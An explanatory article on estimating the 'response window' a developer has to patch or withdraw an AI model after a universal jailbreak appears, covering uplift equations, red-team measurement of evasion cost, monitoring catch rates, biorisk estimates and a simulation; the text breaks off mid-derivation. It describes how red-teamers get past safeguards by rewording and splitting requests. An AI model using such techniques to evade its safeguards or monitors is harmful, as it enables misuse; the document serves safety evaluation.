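# Response windows after deployment: estimating the time available to patch or withdraw an AI model once a jailbreak is known

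## What is a response window, and where does the idea come from?

A response window is the time between when a jailbreak for a deployed AI model appears and when the estimated risk of misuse reaches the highest level the developer has agreed to accept. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Safeguards are the measures that keep users from getting harmful help: training the model to refuse, screening requests and answers with classifiers, checking identities, banning accounts, and patching known vulnerabilities.

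A response window is the time a developer has to patch a model or cut off access to it after someone reports a jailbreak.

At the moment, developers mostly decide for themselves how long to take to respond to a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that laboratories listen to reports of jailbreaks but set the timetable for a fix unilaterally. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these laboratories before release. In traditional computer security, the convention is an embargo of a few months, during which the finder keeps quiet and the vendor repairs the flaw. Whether a few months would be tolerable for an AI model depends on what people could do with the jailbreak in the meantime, and how soon. A government may also make the decision instead of the developer, as the United States did when it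 shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak, days after launch.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) turned the question into a calculation in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. The six authors came from Redwood Research (an AI safety research group), the research training programme MATS, MIT, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing advanced models. They offer a method, which they illustrate with a hypothetical developer and hypothetical numbers.

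### The vocabulary

Jailbreaks vary widely in what they unlock. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an industry benchmark, attacks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65% on average across all the systems, hazards and attacks tested, a real loss of safety that still left most responses safe.

Response windows concern universal jailbreaks, a more serious kind that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak strictly, as a procedure, automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that rewrites any question so that the model answers as it would without safeguards. Few real jailbreaks seem to meet this definition. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which argues that the company's protections suffice for models that might help novices obtain weapons of mass destruction, says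 that the jailbreaks outside testers found usually produced less detailed answers than an unguarded model gives. Still, Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques.

The attackers in the calculation are novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. They define a misuse attempt as an effort of more than two weeks to cause large-scale harm. Annualised risk is the expected harm per year if attempts kept succeeding at their present rate. If that rate would produce one success every fifty years, the annualised risk is 0.02 successful attempts a year, which one can multiply by the expected deaths or financial damage per success. The risk threshold, R* (T in the paper), is the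 annualised risk that the developer has committed not to exceed.

If a developer's published framework describes risk levels in words, the method first converts them into a number. Anthropic declined to do this, writing that the risk of AI helping individuals to build such weapons "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". It instead set itself a qualitative test, which requires significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm. Without a number for R*, there is no crossing point and so no window to calculate. Clymer and colleagues concede that theirs is a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. That seems right, so long as nobody treats the result as a deadline accurate to the day.

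A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The practice goes back to the British nuclear industry of the 1960s. For a weak AI model, the argument can simply be that the model is not capable of the harm. AISI expects more capable systems to need more complex arguments, such as that appropriate safeguards prevent misuse. Anyone who argues from safeguards also has to account for what happens when they fail.

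### Why there is any time at all

A universal jailbreak can remove a model's safeguards immediately, but the resulting harm takes longer. Suppose the jailbreak appears on a public forum. A novice who starts a harmful project that day still has weeks or months of work ahead, though less than before. A novice who is already halfway through works faster from then on. Successes gradually become more frequent, because the people working on these projects have had the unguarded model for a growing share of their work. Eventually everyone still working started after the jailbreak appeared, and the rate of success settles at a higher level.

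The response window is the time this rising curve takes to reach R*, which is three months in the example that Clymer and colleagues simulate. Its length depends on where the curve starts as well as how steeply it climbs, so a developer that launches with its risk just under R* has hardly any time to respond.

The premise that large-scale harm takes a novice this long rests on expert judgement. Anthropic consulted Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and others, and expects the highest-priority threats to take weeks to months and dozens of queries to the model. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a blog post from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2, assumes that bioterrorism would take at least hundreds of queries and possibly thousands, though its main author said he was not a biosecurity expert. Both estimates involve many queries, but the numbers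 differ by perhaps a factor of ten.

The number of queries matters for another reason, since each one gives the developer a chance to catch the user. Redwood Research supposed that monitoring flags a given harmful query with a probability of only 5%, and that the project needs 100 queries. The chance of catching the user before the end is then 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. By the same formula it drops to 79% for thirty queries and 40% for ten. (The formula treats the queries as independent. A jailbreak that reliably fooled the monitor as well as the model would break it.)

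There is almost no response window if a handful of answers is enough to cause serious harm. Clymer and colleagues say that a month is too slow if a universal jailbreak lets a user cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such fast harms as an open question. Redwood Research considered whether between one and thirty very good answers would be dangerous. It thought they would probably not help much, but granted that this might be a crux. Anthropic also admits that its protection is weaker against threats that require only a little guidance.

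Anthropic also raises a less obvious case, in which a novice gets a good plan from the model in one short session and then spends months carrying it out alone. A patch released during those months could not prevent the harm. A response window therefore exists only if the attacker needs the model for a long period, however long the project takes. Anthropic provisionally left cases like the novice's out of its main analysis, reasoning that someone with months to spend would benefit far more from continuing advice. It says it has no confident view of how likely such cases are.

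The idea of a response window fits cybercrime badly for a different reason. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so Redwood Research attributed the danger to cheaper labour. It estimated that keeping the damage under $100 million might only require keeping criminal queries below about 100,000. This kind of risk would rise with the volume of use, so a calculation about individual novices working on projects of several weeks would not capture it.

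### From "promptly" to a number

Developers promised to fix jailbreaks quickly before anyone had calculated how quickly they needed to. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect on 14 May 2025, since replaced, required the company to show that it would identify and fix jailbreaks "promptly enough" to prevent a meaningful increase in an adversary's ability to cause catastrophic harm, but it did not specify a number of days.

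AISI approached the problem through safeguard testing. Red teams, the people a developer or institute pays to attack a model's safeguards, can report how hard a model is to jailbreak. But *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, AISI's introduction to the paper, describes it as an unsolved question which measurements to use and what values would be good enough for a given level of risk. The paper addresses this with an uplift model, a calculation that converts red-team results and expert estimates into annualised risk. A developer can then use the uplift model to ask what would happen if the safeguards failed.

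Clymer and colleagues have their developer follow three policies:

1. Before deployment, evaluate the model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards, and release the model only if the estimated risk is below the threshold.
2. During deployment, keep evaluating. The red team may spend months on the search, and may look for jailbreaks on the internet or buy them on the dark web, as a novice could.
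3. Correct a dangerous deployment within one month. If an evaluation predicts that risk will exceed the threshold, the developer improves the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access.

Testing continues after launch because many more people can then attack the model. Most of them may intend no harm, but they find and share jailbreaks, which a novice with worse intentions can then use. A good test result before launch therefore can't be assumed to hold for as long as the model is in use.

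### Where the window enters the safety case

The paper's safety case is a tree of claims, with the claim at the top that the AI assistant does not raise risk above the threshold. Three of the claims further down concern the window:

- C2.1: the developer will correct the deployment within one month of identifying the rise in risk.
- C2.2.4: the uplift model gives an upper bound on the risk that would emerge over the next month or more if the safeguards suddenly ceased to work.
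- C2.3: the bound on risk one month ahead is below the threshold, so a correction within the month keeps risk below it.

Write W for the response window and L for the response latency, the time from the appearance of a jailbreak to an effective correction. Write G for the grace period, the response latency to which the developer commits in advance. The argument then needs

L ≤ G < W.

The left half comes from C2.1, and the right half comes from C2.2.4 and C2.3. Both must hold on every day of the deployment, because the jailbreak may appear on any day.

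In the paper's summary, the month in C2.1 starts when the developer identifies risk increasing *towards* the threshold, but in the full safety case it starts when the developer identifies risk *above* the threshold. Only the summary's version supports the conclusion, because the other would allow risk to stay over the limit for up to a month. Both versions start the month at identification, whereas W runs from the day the jailbreak exists, whether or not the developer knows of it. A developer that takes three weeks to notice the jailbreak and then uses its full month therefore has a latency of about seven weeks. However, a footnote in the paper counts the time taken to notice as part of the month, as the inequality requires.

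The logic holds, but C2.1 relies on the developer following its own stated policies, and C2.2.4 relies on expert assessment that the simulation's assumptions are conservative.

The one-month figure is not based on evidence. Clymer and colleagues call it arbitrary, a stand-in for however long a developer conservatively expects to need. It leaves a comfortable margin in their example only because the simulated window is three times as long. Anthropic's safeguards report uses a similar figure. If Anthropic learns of a change that could materially weaken the report's argument, the executive responsible for its scaling policy is to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. The published report does not derive that number from a model of risk either.

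### Three durations that are easy to confuse

Clymer and colleagues use "latency" for both the three months that risk takes to cross the threshold and the month that the developer takes to react. Published figures on how long it takes to *find* a jailbreak measure a third duration.

Of these, finding a jailbreak has been measured the most. Anthropic ran a public challenge against an earlier version of its classifiers, in which 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions and four people got through all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, with a mean of 50. AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain categories of malicious request. Such figures can help a developer estimate how often it will face a universal jailbreak, but not how long it will have to respond, because someone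 who copies a published method does not have to repeat the work of finding it.

A jailbreak that takes hours of extra work for each new question is a partial exception, because it slows down everyone who uses it and so lengthens the window. Even testers who already had seven of the eight answers needed at least three more hours of work to get the last one.

The response window describes what happens if the developer does nothing. It depends on how long novices' projects take, how many novices there are, how much the unguarded model helps them, and how far below R* the risk stood at the start. It also depends on the nature of the jailbreak. Two of the four axes in Anthropic's 2026 draft scale of jailbreak severity concern how quickly a jailbreak can become a real-world problem. They cover how much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack and how easily an attacker can get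 hold of it. The 2025 simulation assumes the worst case on both, with every novice benefiting from the first day.

Response latency is the time the developer takes to respond. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it could often adjust its classifiers in 1 to 10 days, but that an attack exposing a fundamental weakness might require new defences that take weeks to months. These slower repairs can take longer than a one-month grace period, in which case the developer would have to restrict access to keep its commitment.

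In one forecast, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. This figure combines the time a fix takes with the time until the next jailbreak. The rate is one day in ten if a fix takes one day and the next nine days are free of such jailbreaks, but also if a fix takes ten days and the next ninety are free of them. If the response window is three months, either fix comes in time, but if it is one week, the ten-day fix comes too late.

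## How much risk does a model carry while its safeguards hold?

A developer can use the uplift model to estimate the risk on the day before a jailbreak appears. Most of the same inputs also determine how fast risk rises once the safeguards fail, so an error in them affects both estimates.

### The inputs

Clymer and colleagues compare three situations: nobody has the AI model ("none"), people have it without safeguards ("pre", for pre-mitigation), and people have it with safeguards in place ("post").

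Experts on the threat supply four of the inputs:

- a, the number of misuse attempts they expect in a year;
- D, the damage they expect from one successful attempt;
- f(t), the distribution of the time t that people put into an attempt;
- p_none(t), the probability that an attempt succeeds after time t if the person has no AI model.

The same experts use tests of the model's dangerous capabilities to estimate two more quantities. One is p_pre(t), the probability of success after time t with the unsafeguarded model. The other is Q, the number of hazardous requests a novice would make per day without safeguards.

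Red-teaming provides the last input, the evasion cost E(r), which is the total time an attacker has to spend getting past the safeguards to have r requests answered. The uplift model then derives p_post(t), the probability of success with the safeguarded model, from the inputs.

### The four equations

Equation 1 defines uplift as a difference between two risks:

U(post) = R(post) − R(none)

The developer answers only for the harm that its model adds, so it subtracts the harm that would have happened anyway. Equation 2 gives that background risk:

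R(none) = aD ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

The integral averages the chance of success over all attempt lengths, weighting each length by how common it is. Multiplying this average by the number of attempts per year and the damage per success gives the expected damage per year.

Equation 2 in the paper has p_pre(t) where it should have p_none(t). This must be a mistake, because the paper defines p_none(t) but has no other use for it. As printed, the expression gives the risk from an *unsafeguarded* model. Subtracting it in equation 1 would give every safeguarded model an uplift of zero or less, however weak its safeguards.

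Equation 3 has the same form, with the safeguarded model's curve:

R(post) = aD ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

Equation 4 supplies that curve:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

A novice who makes Q requests a day to a model without safeguards reaches the r-th request after r/Q days. With safeguards, the same progress takes E(r) days longer. Under Equation 4, the novice is then just as likely to have succeeded as they would have been at the earlier date without safeguards. In this analysis, safeguards therefore only delay people and never make anything impossible. Risk falls because many people give up before they have put in the extra time.

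### A worked example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that novices start 20 attempts a year (a = 20) and that D = 1, so risk is the number of successes. The time they put into each attempt follows an exponential distribution with a mean of half a year, so they give up at a constant rate, m = 2 per year, however long they have already worked.

Suppose that someone who works for t years with the unsafeguarded model succeeds with probability p_pre(t) = 1 − exp(−kt), where k = 0.5 per year. The probability of success is then 22% after six months of work and 39% after a year. For simplicity, suppose also that novices never succeed without the model, so uplift equals risk.

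The integral now has a simple answer:

R = aD · k/(k + m)

The fraction k/(k + m) is the chance that a person succeeds before giving up. For the unsafeguarded model it is 0.5/2.5 = 0.2, so the annualised risk is 20 × 0.2 = 4.0 successes a year.

Now suppose safeguards add 4.8 days of work to each request an attacker makes, and Q is 5 requests a day. Each request then accounts for 0.2 + 4.8 = 5 days instead of 0.2, so all the work takes 25 times as long. By equation 4, k falls to 0.5/25 = 0.02 per year, and the annualised risk is 20 × 0.02/2.02, or about 0.2 successes a year (one every five years).

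### How a red team measures evasion cost

In practice, the 4.8 days would come from an experiment. The developer gives a red team a set of requests that represent what a novice would need to ask to cause the harm, and records how long the team takes to get them answered. Red-teamers may word a request however they like, break it into parts, and assemble an answer from several conversations. A grader scores each answer between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the unsafeguarded model's answer. When the score is high enough, the red-teamer moves on to another request. The evasion-cost curve plots the total time spent against the number of requests answered.

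Several of the rules make the red-teamers' job easier than a novice's would be, so the curve errs low and the risk estimate errs high. Red-teamers can start with the easiest requests, while a novice needs answers in the order the work demands. After a wrong submission they have at most a short wait, whereas wrong information would set a real project back. The developer hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards, pays them a bonus for getting through, and drops those who do much worse than the rest. It also excludes anyone who owns shares in the company, since they would gain from a launch.

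The hypothetical developer patches known vulnerabilities every 24 hours. A novice who finds a jailbreak can use only a few answers before the next patch, because the rest of the day goes on other work. A red-teamer who finds the same jailbreak could get through the entire set of requests in one sitting, which would make the safeguards look weaker than they are. In the test, the developer therefore also patches after every three answered requests, because the experts judged that a novice would gain nothing from more than three answers in a day.

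The main test leaves out account bans. AISI explains that testing every safeguard at once is often impractical, so in the paper's method the developer measures the parts separately and then combines them. A separate red-teaming exercise measures how long bans delay an attacker. Experts adjust the result for tricks that a red team can't legally try, and the developer adds the adjusted time to E(r). For instance, if the developer banned an account after every ten harmful answers and a usable replacement took ten days to arrange, bans would add one day per request.

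The developer then has to extend the curve beyond what the red team measured, because Equation 4 requires E(r) for every number of requests a novice might make. The safety case also requires a curve that still holds between evaluations. Clymer and colleagues consider this extrapolation difficult enough that they recommend continuous testing, and they advise more conservative methods for a developer that tests only occasionally.

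The running example extends the curve as a straight line, so the hundredth request takes the same 4.8 days as the first. A real curve might steepen, because red-teamers start with the easy requests, or go almost flat once someone finds a jailbreak that works on every request.

A one-off delay reduces risk much less than a delay on every request. Suppose a novice spends ten days finding a jailbreak and no more time getting past the safeguards after that. In the running example, a one-off delay of c years multiplies the unsafeguarded risk by exp(−mc), so ten days would lower it only from 4.0 to 3.8 successes a year. The one-off delay would have to be about eighteen months to reduce risk as much as 4.8 days per request does. A red-team report that gives only the hours to the *first* successful jailbreak is therefore of little use for estimating risk. The estimate requires the time added to later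 requests, which depends heavily on whether patching makes the attacker start again.

These calculations are unnecessary if getting an answer past a model's safeguards clearly takes more time than the answer would save, because a novice then does better without the model. The equations are for less clear cases.

### What a laboratory trial found

An experiment can in principle measure p_none and p_pre by giving some novices an AI model and others only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group could use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and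 OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Together, the tasks modelled the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. People in the AI group also tended to get further through each task, even when they did not finish it. Hong and colleagues pooled the data in a post hoc statistical model and estimated that the AI models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

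The trial had little power to detect a modest effect because so few people in either group finished. Its planners had assumed completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that a trial should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold uplift. They also find that the uplift studies published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have samples that are too small, lack control groups, or use methods too different to compare. The wet-lab trial is informative by comparison, because its interval makes a fivefold average uplift look unlikely for the models and users it tested.

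A developer can learn much less from the trial about the absolute values of p_none and p_pre. The organisers provided the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project. These simplifications would make success rates higher than in a real attempt. But the rates could also be too low, because participants had only part of each working day for eight weeks and models have improved since the summer of 2025. The paper reporting the trial warns against using it as an estimate of worst-case risk.

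The running example sets p_none to zero, so it leaves out the risk from novices who would succeed without any model. In the result, the pooled estimate of the AI advantage for the core sequence is a factor of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If that factor applied to the running example, novices would succeed about 3.0 times a year without any model and 4.0 times with the unsafeguarded one, so three quarters of the risk would not be uplift.

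It also shows that equation 4 does not account for novices who would stop fighting the safeguards and work without the model. The equation would still give a safeguarded risk of 0.2, far below the 3.0 for no model at all, and equation 1 would return an uplift of −2.8, as if offering people a heavily guarded model prevented attacks. The actual uplift would be close to zero, so a developer should not let p_post fall below p_none in the calculation.

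Vaccaro and colleagues define uplift differently, as performance with the model divided by performance without it. This ratio is easier to compare across studies, but it can't replace the difference in equation 1. A fivefold increase in a one-in-a-million chance has very different consequences from a fivefold increase in a one-in-ten chance, even though the ratio is the same. If nobody succeeds without the model, as in the running example, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning sign, since the model has made someone capable of a harm they couldn't have caused before.

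### How many requests a day

The trial also offers some evidence on Q. Participants with AI models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day, compared with 5 requests in the running example and 3 in the paper's safety case. One hazardous request may take several prompts, and many prompts are harmless, but the gap still suggests that a developer's estimate of Q could easily be several times too high or too low.

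In equation 4, a higher Q lowers the estimated risk, because the novice then has to get more requests past the safeguards to make the same progress. In the running example, with the time per request still at 4.8 days, the risk is 0.32 successes a year at 3 requests a day, 0.2 at 5, and less than 0.05 at 23. The paper's advice to set Q at an upper bound, to be on the safe side, therefore makes the equation's estimate less cautious. A developer that wants to be conservative should use a low Q in the equation and a high Q only in the red-team test, where it lets the team collect more answers between patches.

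### How long people persist, and how many try

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) is the most detailed public attempt to estimate the remaining inputs for biology. Righetti works at GovAI, a research non-profit, and is a senior author of the wet-lab trial. His model covers individuals and groups of up to five who try to start an epidemic. It multiplies the number of people with the education and money to try by the share who could succeed in a laboratory, the share who would get past practical obstacles and the police, the share who would want to try in a given year, the chance that a release would spread, and the number of deaths if it did.

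He estimates f(t) from past terrorist plots and a survey of experts and forecasters. Of those who put in one month, he expects 32% to continue for at least three months, 16% for six, 8% for a year and 4% for two years. Roughly half drop out each time the duration doubles. In the running example, a larger share of novices keeps working at first, with 72% still working after three months, 43% after six and 16% after a year, but only 2% last two years.

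Substituting Righetti's curve would lower the unsafeguarded risk in the example from 4.0 to about 3 successes a year. The safeguarded risk would be about 0.14 if everyone gives up by the end of the second year, and about 0.23 if the pattern of halving continues indefinitely. These estimates differ because, when safeguards make work very slow, a large part of the remaining risk comes from the most persistent people, about whom there is the least evidence.

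Survey respondents also estimated how likely a science graduate would be to synthesise an influenza virus after different amounts of effort, which is close to estimating p_none(t). The median estimates were 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. The chance more than quadruples between three and six months, while the time only doubles, as one would expect if people must learn a lot before they can succeed. The running example uses a simpler curve without this slow start.

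The number of attempts is even harder to estimate. Righetti's central figures are 0.03 attempts a year per million science graduates and 0.01 per million people in a larger, less qualified group. He counts 20 million people in the first group and 200 million in the second, which gives a total of between two and three attempts a year, well below the running example's 20. His 90% interval for science graduates extends a factor of ten above and below his central figure. The forecasts he collected for the same group ranged from 0.01 to 100 attempts per million, though he thought some of the high ones probably came from people who had misread the question.

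Public records do not settle the attempt rate, because the police need not publish the plots they stop. Righetti gives the poison ricin as an example. Official counts imply about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States this century, but some experts he spoke to estimate that more than ten people a year intend to use it. He also doubles his attempt rates for non-specialists in the scenario with capable AI, while the uplift model uses the same attempt rate, a, with and without the AI model.

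### What other risk models estimate

Righetti's full model and a survey he drew on both give annual probabilities of an epidemic, with and without certain hypothetical AI capabilities. The survey, reported in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams et al., 2025), covered 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Six experts and five forecasters also reviewed Righetti's report and gave their own estimates.

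| Source | Event | Without the AI capabilities | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic of over 10,000 deaths, started by an individual or very small group | 0.15% a year (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% a year (0.15–13%) |
| Righetti's reviewers, median | The same | 0.1% a year (0.01–1%) | 0.6% a year (0.1–3.3%) |
| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, median expert | Epidemic of over 100,000 deaths, caused by people | 0.3% a year | 1.5% a year |

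The risk rises five- to sevenfold in each row. The agreement between rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because Righetti used the survey to choose his inputs and his reviewers had read his report. His interval for the scenario with AI covers almost two orders of magnitude.

The right-hand column assumes that AI helps more than the wet-lab trial found. In Righetti's scenario, AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to make an influenza virus and also helps them plan an attack. He estimates that this would result in 14,000 expected deaths a year, compared with 2,000 without AI. By equation 1, an unsafeguarded model with those abilities would have an uplift of 12,000 expected deaths a year.

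Forecasters expect a model to raise epidemic risk by less than it raises success in the laboratory. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with only a twofold rise in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. In the uplift model, by contrast, five times the success rate means five times the risk. The estimates presumably differ in part because novices are only some of the people who could cause an outbreak. After seeing the trial's results, most forecasters slightly lowered their risk estimates.

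In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built risk models for nine kinds of cyberattack. Each multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. This is the same product as in the uplift model, except that one factor is split into two. Nine security experts estimated the effect of AI for one of the risk models, and the team also tried using language models in place of experts to cover all nine. The AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios.

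The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, which have to lie between 0 and 1. The language models estimated lower quantities than people did, and with less uncertainty. A developer that used the models' estimates in a safety case could end up with a risk estimate that is lower and more confident than its experts would support. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now.

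The method for handling uncertainty in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) would improve the uplift model. Each expert gives a range for every input, and a computer draws from those ranges many thousands of times to produce a spread of possible risks. In a safety case, a developer claims an upper bound on risk, so it could compare a high percentile of that spread with its threshold. A single best guess might be too low by a factor of ten.

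The effect of the safeguards is easier to estimate than the risk itself. The inputs a and D multiply the risk both with and without safeguards, so they cancel in the ratio between the two. In the running example, the safeguards cut risk about twentyfold whether novices start two attempts a year or two hundred. But R* is an absolute number. The safeguarded risk is 0.02 successes a year with two attempts and 2.0 with two hundred. A developer with a threshold of one success a year would be far below it in the first case, but in the second would be over it on launch day, before anyone had found a jailbreak.

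## How long after a jailbreak does risk cross the threshold?

The four equations assume that safeguards stay as effective as they were on the day of the test, so they give a single level of risk with no timeline. To see how risk changes when the safeguards fail, Clymer and colleagues simulate a deployment day by day and make the safeguards collapse partway through. The developer can run this hypothetical scenario before launch, when nobody has yet found a universal jailbreak.

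### How the simulation works

The simulation begins on launch day, and misuse attempts start at random dates during the simulated period. Each novice uses the safeguarded model until a date the modeller chooses, when a universal jailbreak becomes available to everyone. From then on, every novice in effect has the unsafeguarded model.

Novices who start after the jailbreak follow the unsafeguarded success curve, p_pre, from their first day. For novices who are already partway through, the simulation takes the chance of success they have built up so far and calculates how long someone with the unsafeguarded model would have needed to reach it. They then continue from that point on the unsafeguarded curve.

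In the running example, safeguards make all the work take 25 times as long. After six months with the safeguarded model, a novice has made as much progress as someone with the unsafeguarded model would make in 7.3 days, and has a 1.0% chance of success. If the model is then jailbroken, 30 days later the novice has made as much progress as 37.3 days without safeguards would allow, and the chance of success is 5.0%. Without the jailbreak, it would have been 1.2%.

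Clymer and colleagues plot the annualised risk over many runs of the simulation. The curve rises after launch and levels off many months later. When the jailbreak appears, the curve climbs quickly to a higher plateau. The risk threshold lies between the two plateaus, and the curve crosses it three months after the jailbreak. The plot's parameter settings are hypothetical and are listed on a companion website.

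The first plateau exists because the simulation begins with no novices at work, and they take time to start projects and longer to finish them. The modeller therefore has to let the curve level off before releasing the jailbreak, as Clymer and colleagues do. In the running example, with a threshold of one success a year, a jailbreak on launch day appears to leave 157 days, while one on the plateau leaves only 35. Most of this difference is an artefact, because in reality some people would already be working on such projects when the model came out. If the simulation began with the usual number of novices at work, none of whom had made any progress, a launch-day jailbreak would leave 42 days.

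### Three assumptions

The simulation adds three assumptions to those of the uplift model:

1. Once the safeguards fail, the model behaves like the unsafeguarded model.
2. How fast a novice's chance of success grows depends only on what that chance is now and on which model the novice is using.
3. The jailbreak does not change how many attempts there are or how they are spaced.

The first assumption sets the upper plateau, the second allows the simulation to move a novice from one curve to the other, and the third keeps the number of novices the same before and after the jailbreak. Under the second assumption, two novices with the same chance of success have the same prospects, even if one spent a year trying to get past the safeguards and the other spent two weeks with an open model.

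Reliability engineers have used the same rule for decades. To estimate how long a durable device will last, they test it under high stress, such as a raised temperature, and often increase the stress partway through. They then have to work out how much of the device's life the gentler period used up. The standard method is the cumulative exposure model, which *Robust Rao-type tests for step-stress accelerated life-tests under interval-monitoring* (2024) attributes to Nelson in 1980. The model assumes that remaining life depends on the damage so far and the present stress, not on how the damage came about. Engineers can therefore convert time at the old stress into equivalent time at the new one by multiplying it by the ratio of the typical lifetime at the new stress to that at the old. Six months was converted into 7.3 days in the same way, with a ratio of one to 25.

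The rule is convenient, but data can rarely show that it is wrong. *Checking the Cumulative Exposure Model* (2026) repeats a warning from the statisticians Escobar and Meeker that accelerated tests usually have little power to detect anything but serious faults in the assumed model. Engineers can at least count the failures in those tests, while an AI developer has no comparable record of novices who were halfway through a project when the model's safeguards disappeared.

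### The procedure, and a step that counts progress twice

Clymer and colleagues print pseudo-code for a single run, an outline of the program in something close to ordinary language. In words, it does the following:

1. Draw a starting date for each attempt, with every day equally likely.
2. For each day and each attempt, work out the chance of success that the novice has built up by then. This is zero before the attempt starts. Between the start and the jailbreak it comes from the safeguarded curve, p_post, and after the jailbreak it comes from the conversion described above.
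3. Multiply that by the chance that the attempt ends on that day.
4. Add up the results for all attempts to get the expected number of successes on that day. Multiply by 365 and by the damage per success to get the annualised risk.

Only the starting dates in a run are random. The program then adds up probabilities, so a run can produce 0.003 expected successes on a given day. With only 20 attempts a year, the curve from one run would still be uneven, which is a reason to combine many runs.

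The second step appears to contain an error. Write s for the time a novice had worked before the jailbreak, u for the time since, and s′ for the equivalent time with the unsafeguarded model, so that p_pre(s′) = p_post(s). As printed, the pseudo-code gives the chance of success after the jailbreak as

p_post(s) + p_pre(s′ + u)

The second term already includes the progress from before the jailbreak, because it starts from s′ and not from zero. The first term adds that progress again. The corrected step is

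p_pre(s′ + u)

Setting u to zero checks this. The corrected step then gives p_post(s), the probability the novice had just before learning of the jailbreak. The printed version gives twice that, so a novice who had already reached 60% would be assigned a probability of 120%. The engineering rule also requires that the probability not jump at the change. *Robust inference for intermittently-monitored step-stress tests under Weibull lifetime distributions* (2022) describes shifting the lifetime so that the proportion of survivors is the same under both stress levels at the moment of change, which keeps the distribution continuous.

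In the running example, the extra term doubles the annualised risk on the day of the jailbreak, from 0.20 to 0.40 successes a year. This error shrinks as the older attempts end. The error would shorten the window from 35 days to about 26 if the threshold is one success a year, and from 94 days to about 85 if it is two. A developer that copied the pseudo-code would therefore be too cautious, at least on this point.

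Two smaller faults also need fixing. The conversion step covers every attempt after the jailbreak date, so for attempts that began after that date, it looks up the novice's progress from before they started. Those novices should follow p_pre from the day they begin. The third step measures an attempt's duration from the start of the simulation instead of the start of the attempt. Taken literally, this would make the risk fade towards zero in a long simulation, because hardly any attempt lasts for years.

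The published curve doesn't fade, and it levels off twice, so the program that drew it probably differs from the printed pseudo-code and may not share its error of counting progress twice. That error is a reason to check any program written from the pseudo-code, but it doesn't show that the three-month figure is wrong.

### A formula for the window

Clymer and colleagues read the crossing point off their plot and give no formula for it. The running example is simple enough to have an exact formula. The derivation below is not from their paper and holds only for the running example's exponential curves.

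Novices start a = 20 attempts a year, and each lasts half a year on average, so about ten are in progress at any time (a/m, where m = 2 is the rate at which people stop). An attempt is *ready* once the novice has made enough progress to succeed. Like the pseudo-code, the derivation counts each success on the day the attempt ends.

Let Y be the expected number of ready attempts. Attempts that are not ready become ready at the rate k, which is 0.02 a year with safeguards and 0.5 without. Ready attempts end at the rate m, like all the others. So Y changes at the rate

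dY/du = k(a/m − Y) − mY

Each ready attempt that ends is a success, and D = 1 in the example, so the annualised risk is R = mY. Multiplying the equation by m and rearranging gives

dR/du = (m + k)(P − R), where P = ak/(m + k)

P is the plateau for that value of k, and it matches the result of the uplift model. In the equation, risk always moves towards the current plateau, and moves faster when it is further away.

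Write P0 for the plateau with safeguards, which is 0.198, and P1 for the plateau without them, which is 4.0. Write k1 for the unsafeguarded rate of 0.5. If risk is at P0 when the jailbreak appears, then u years later it is

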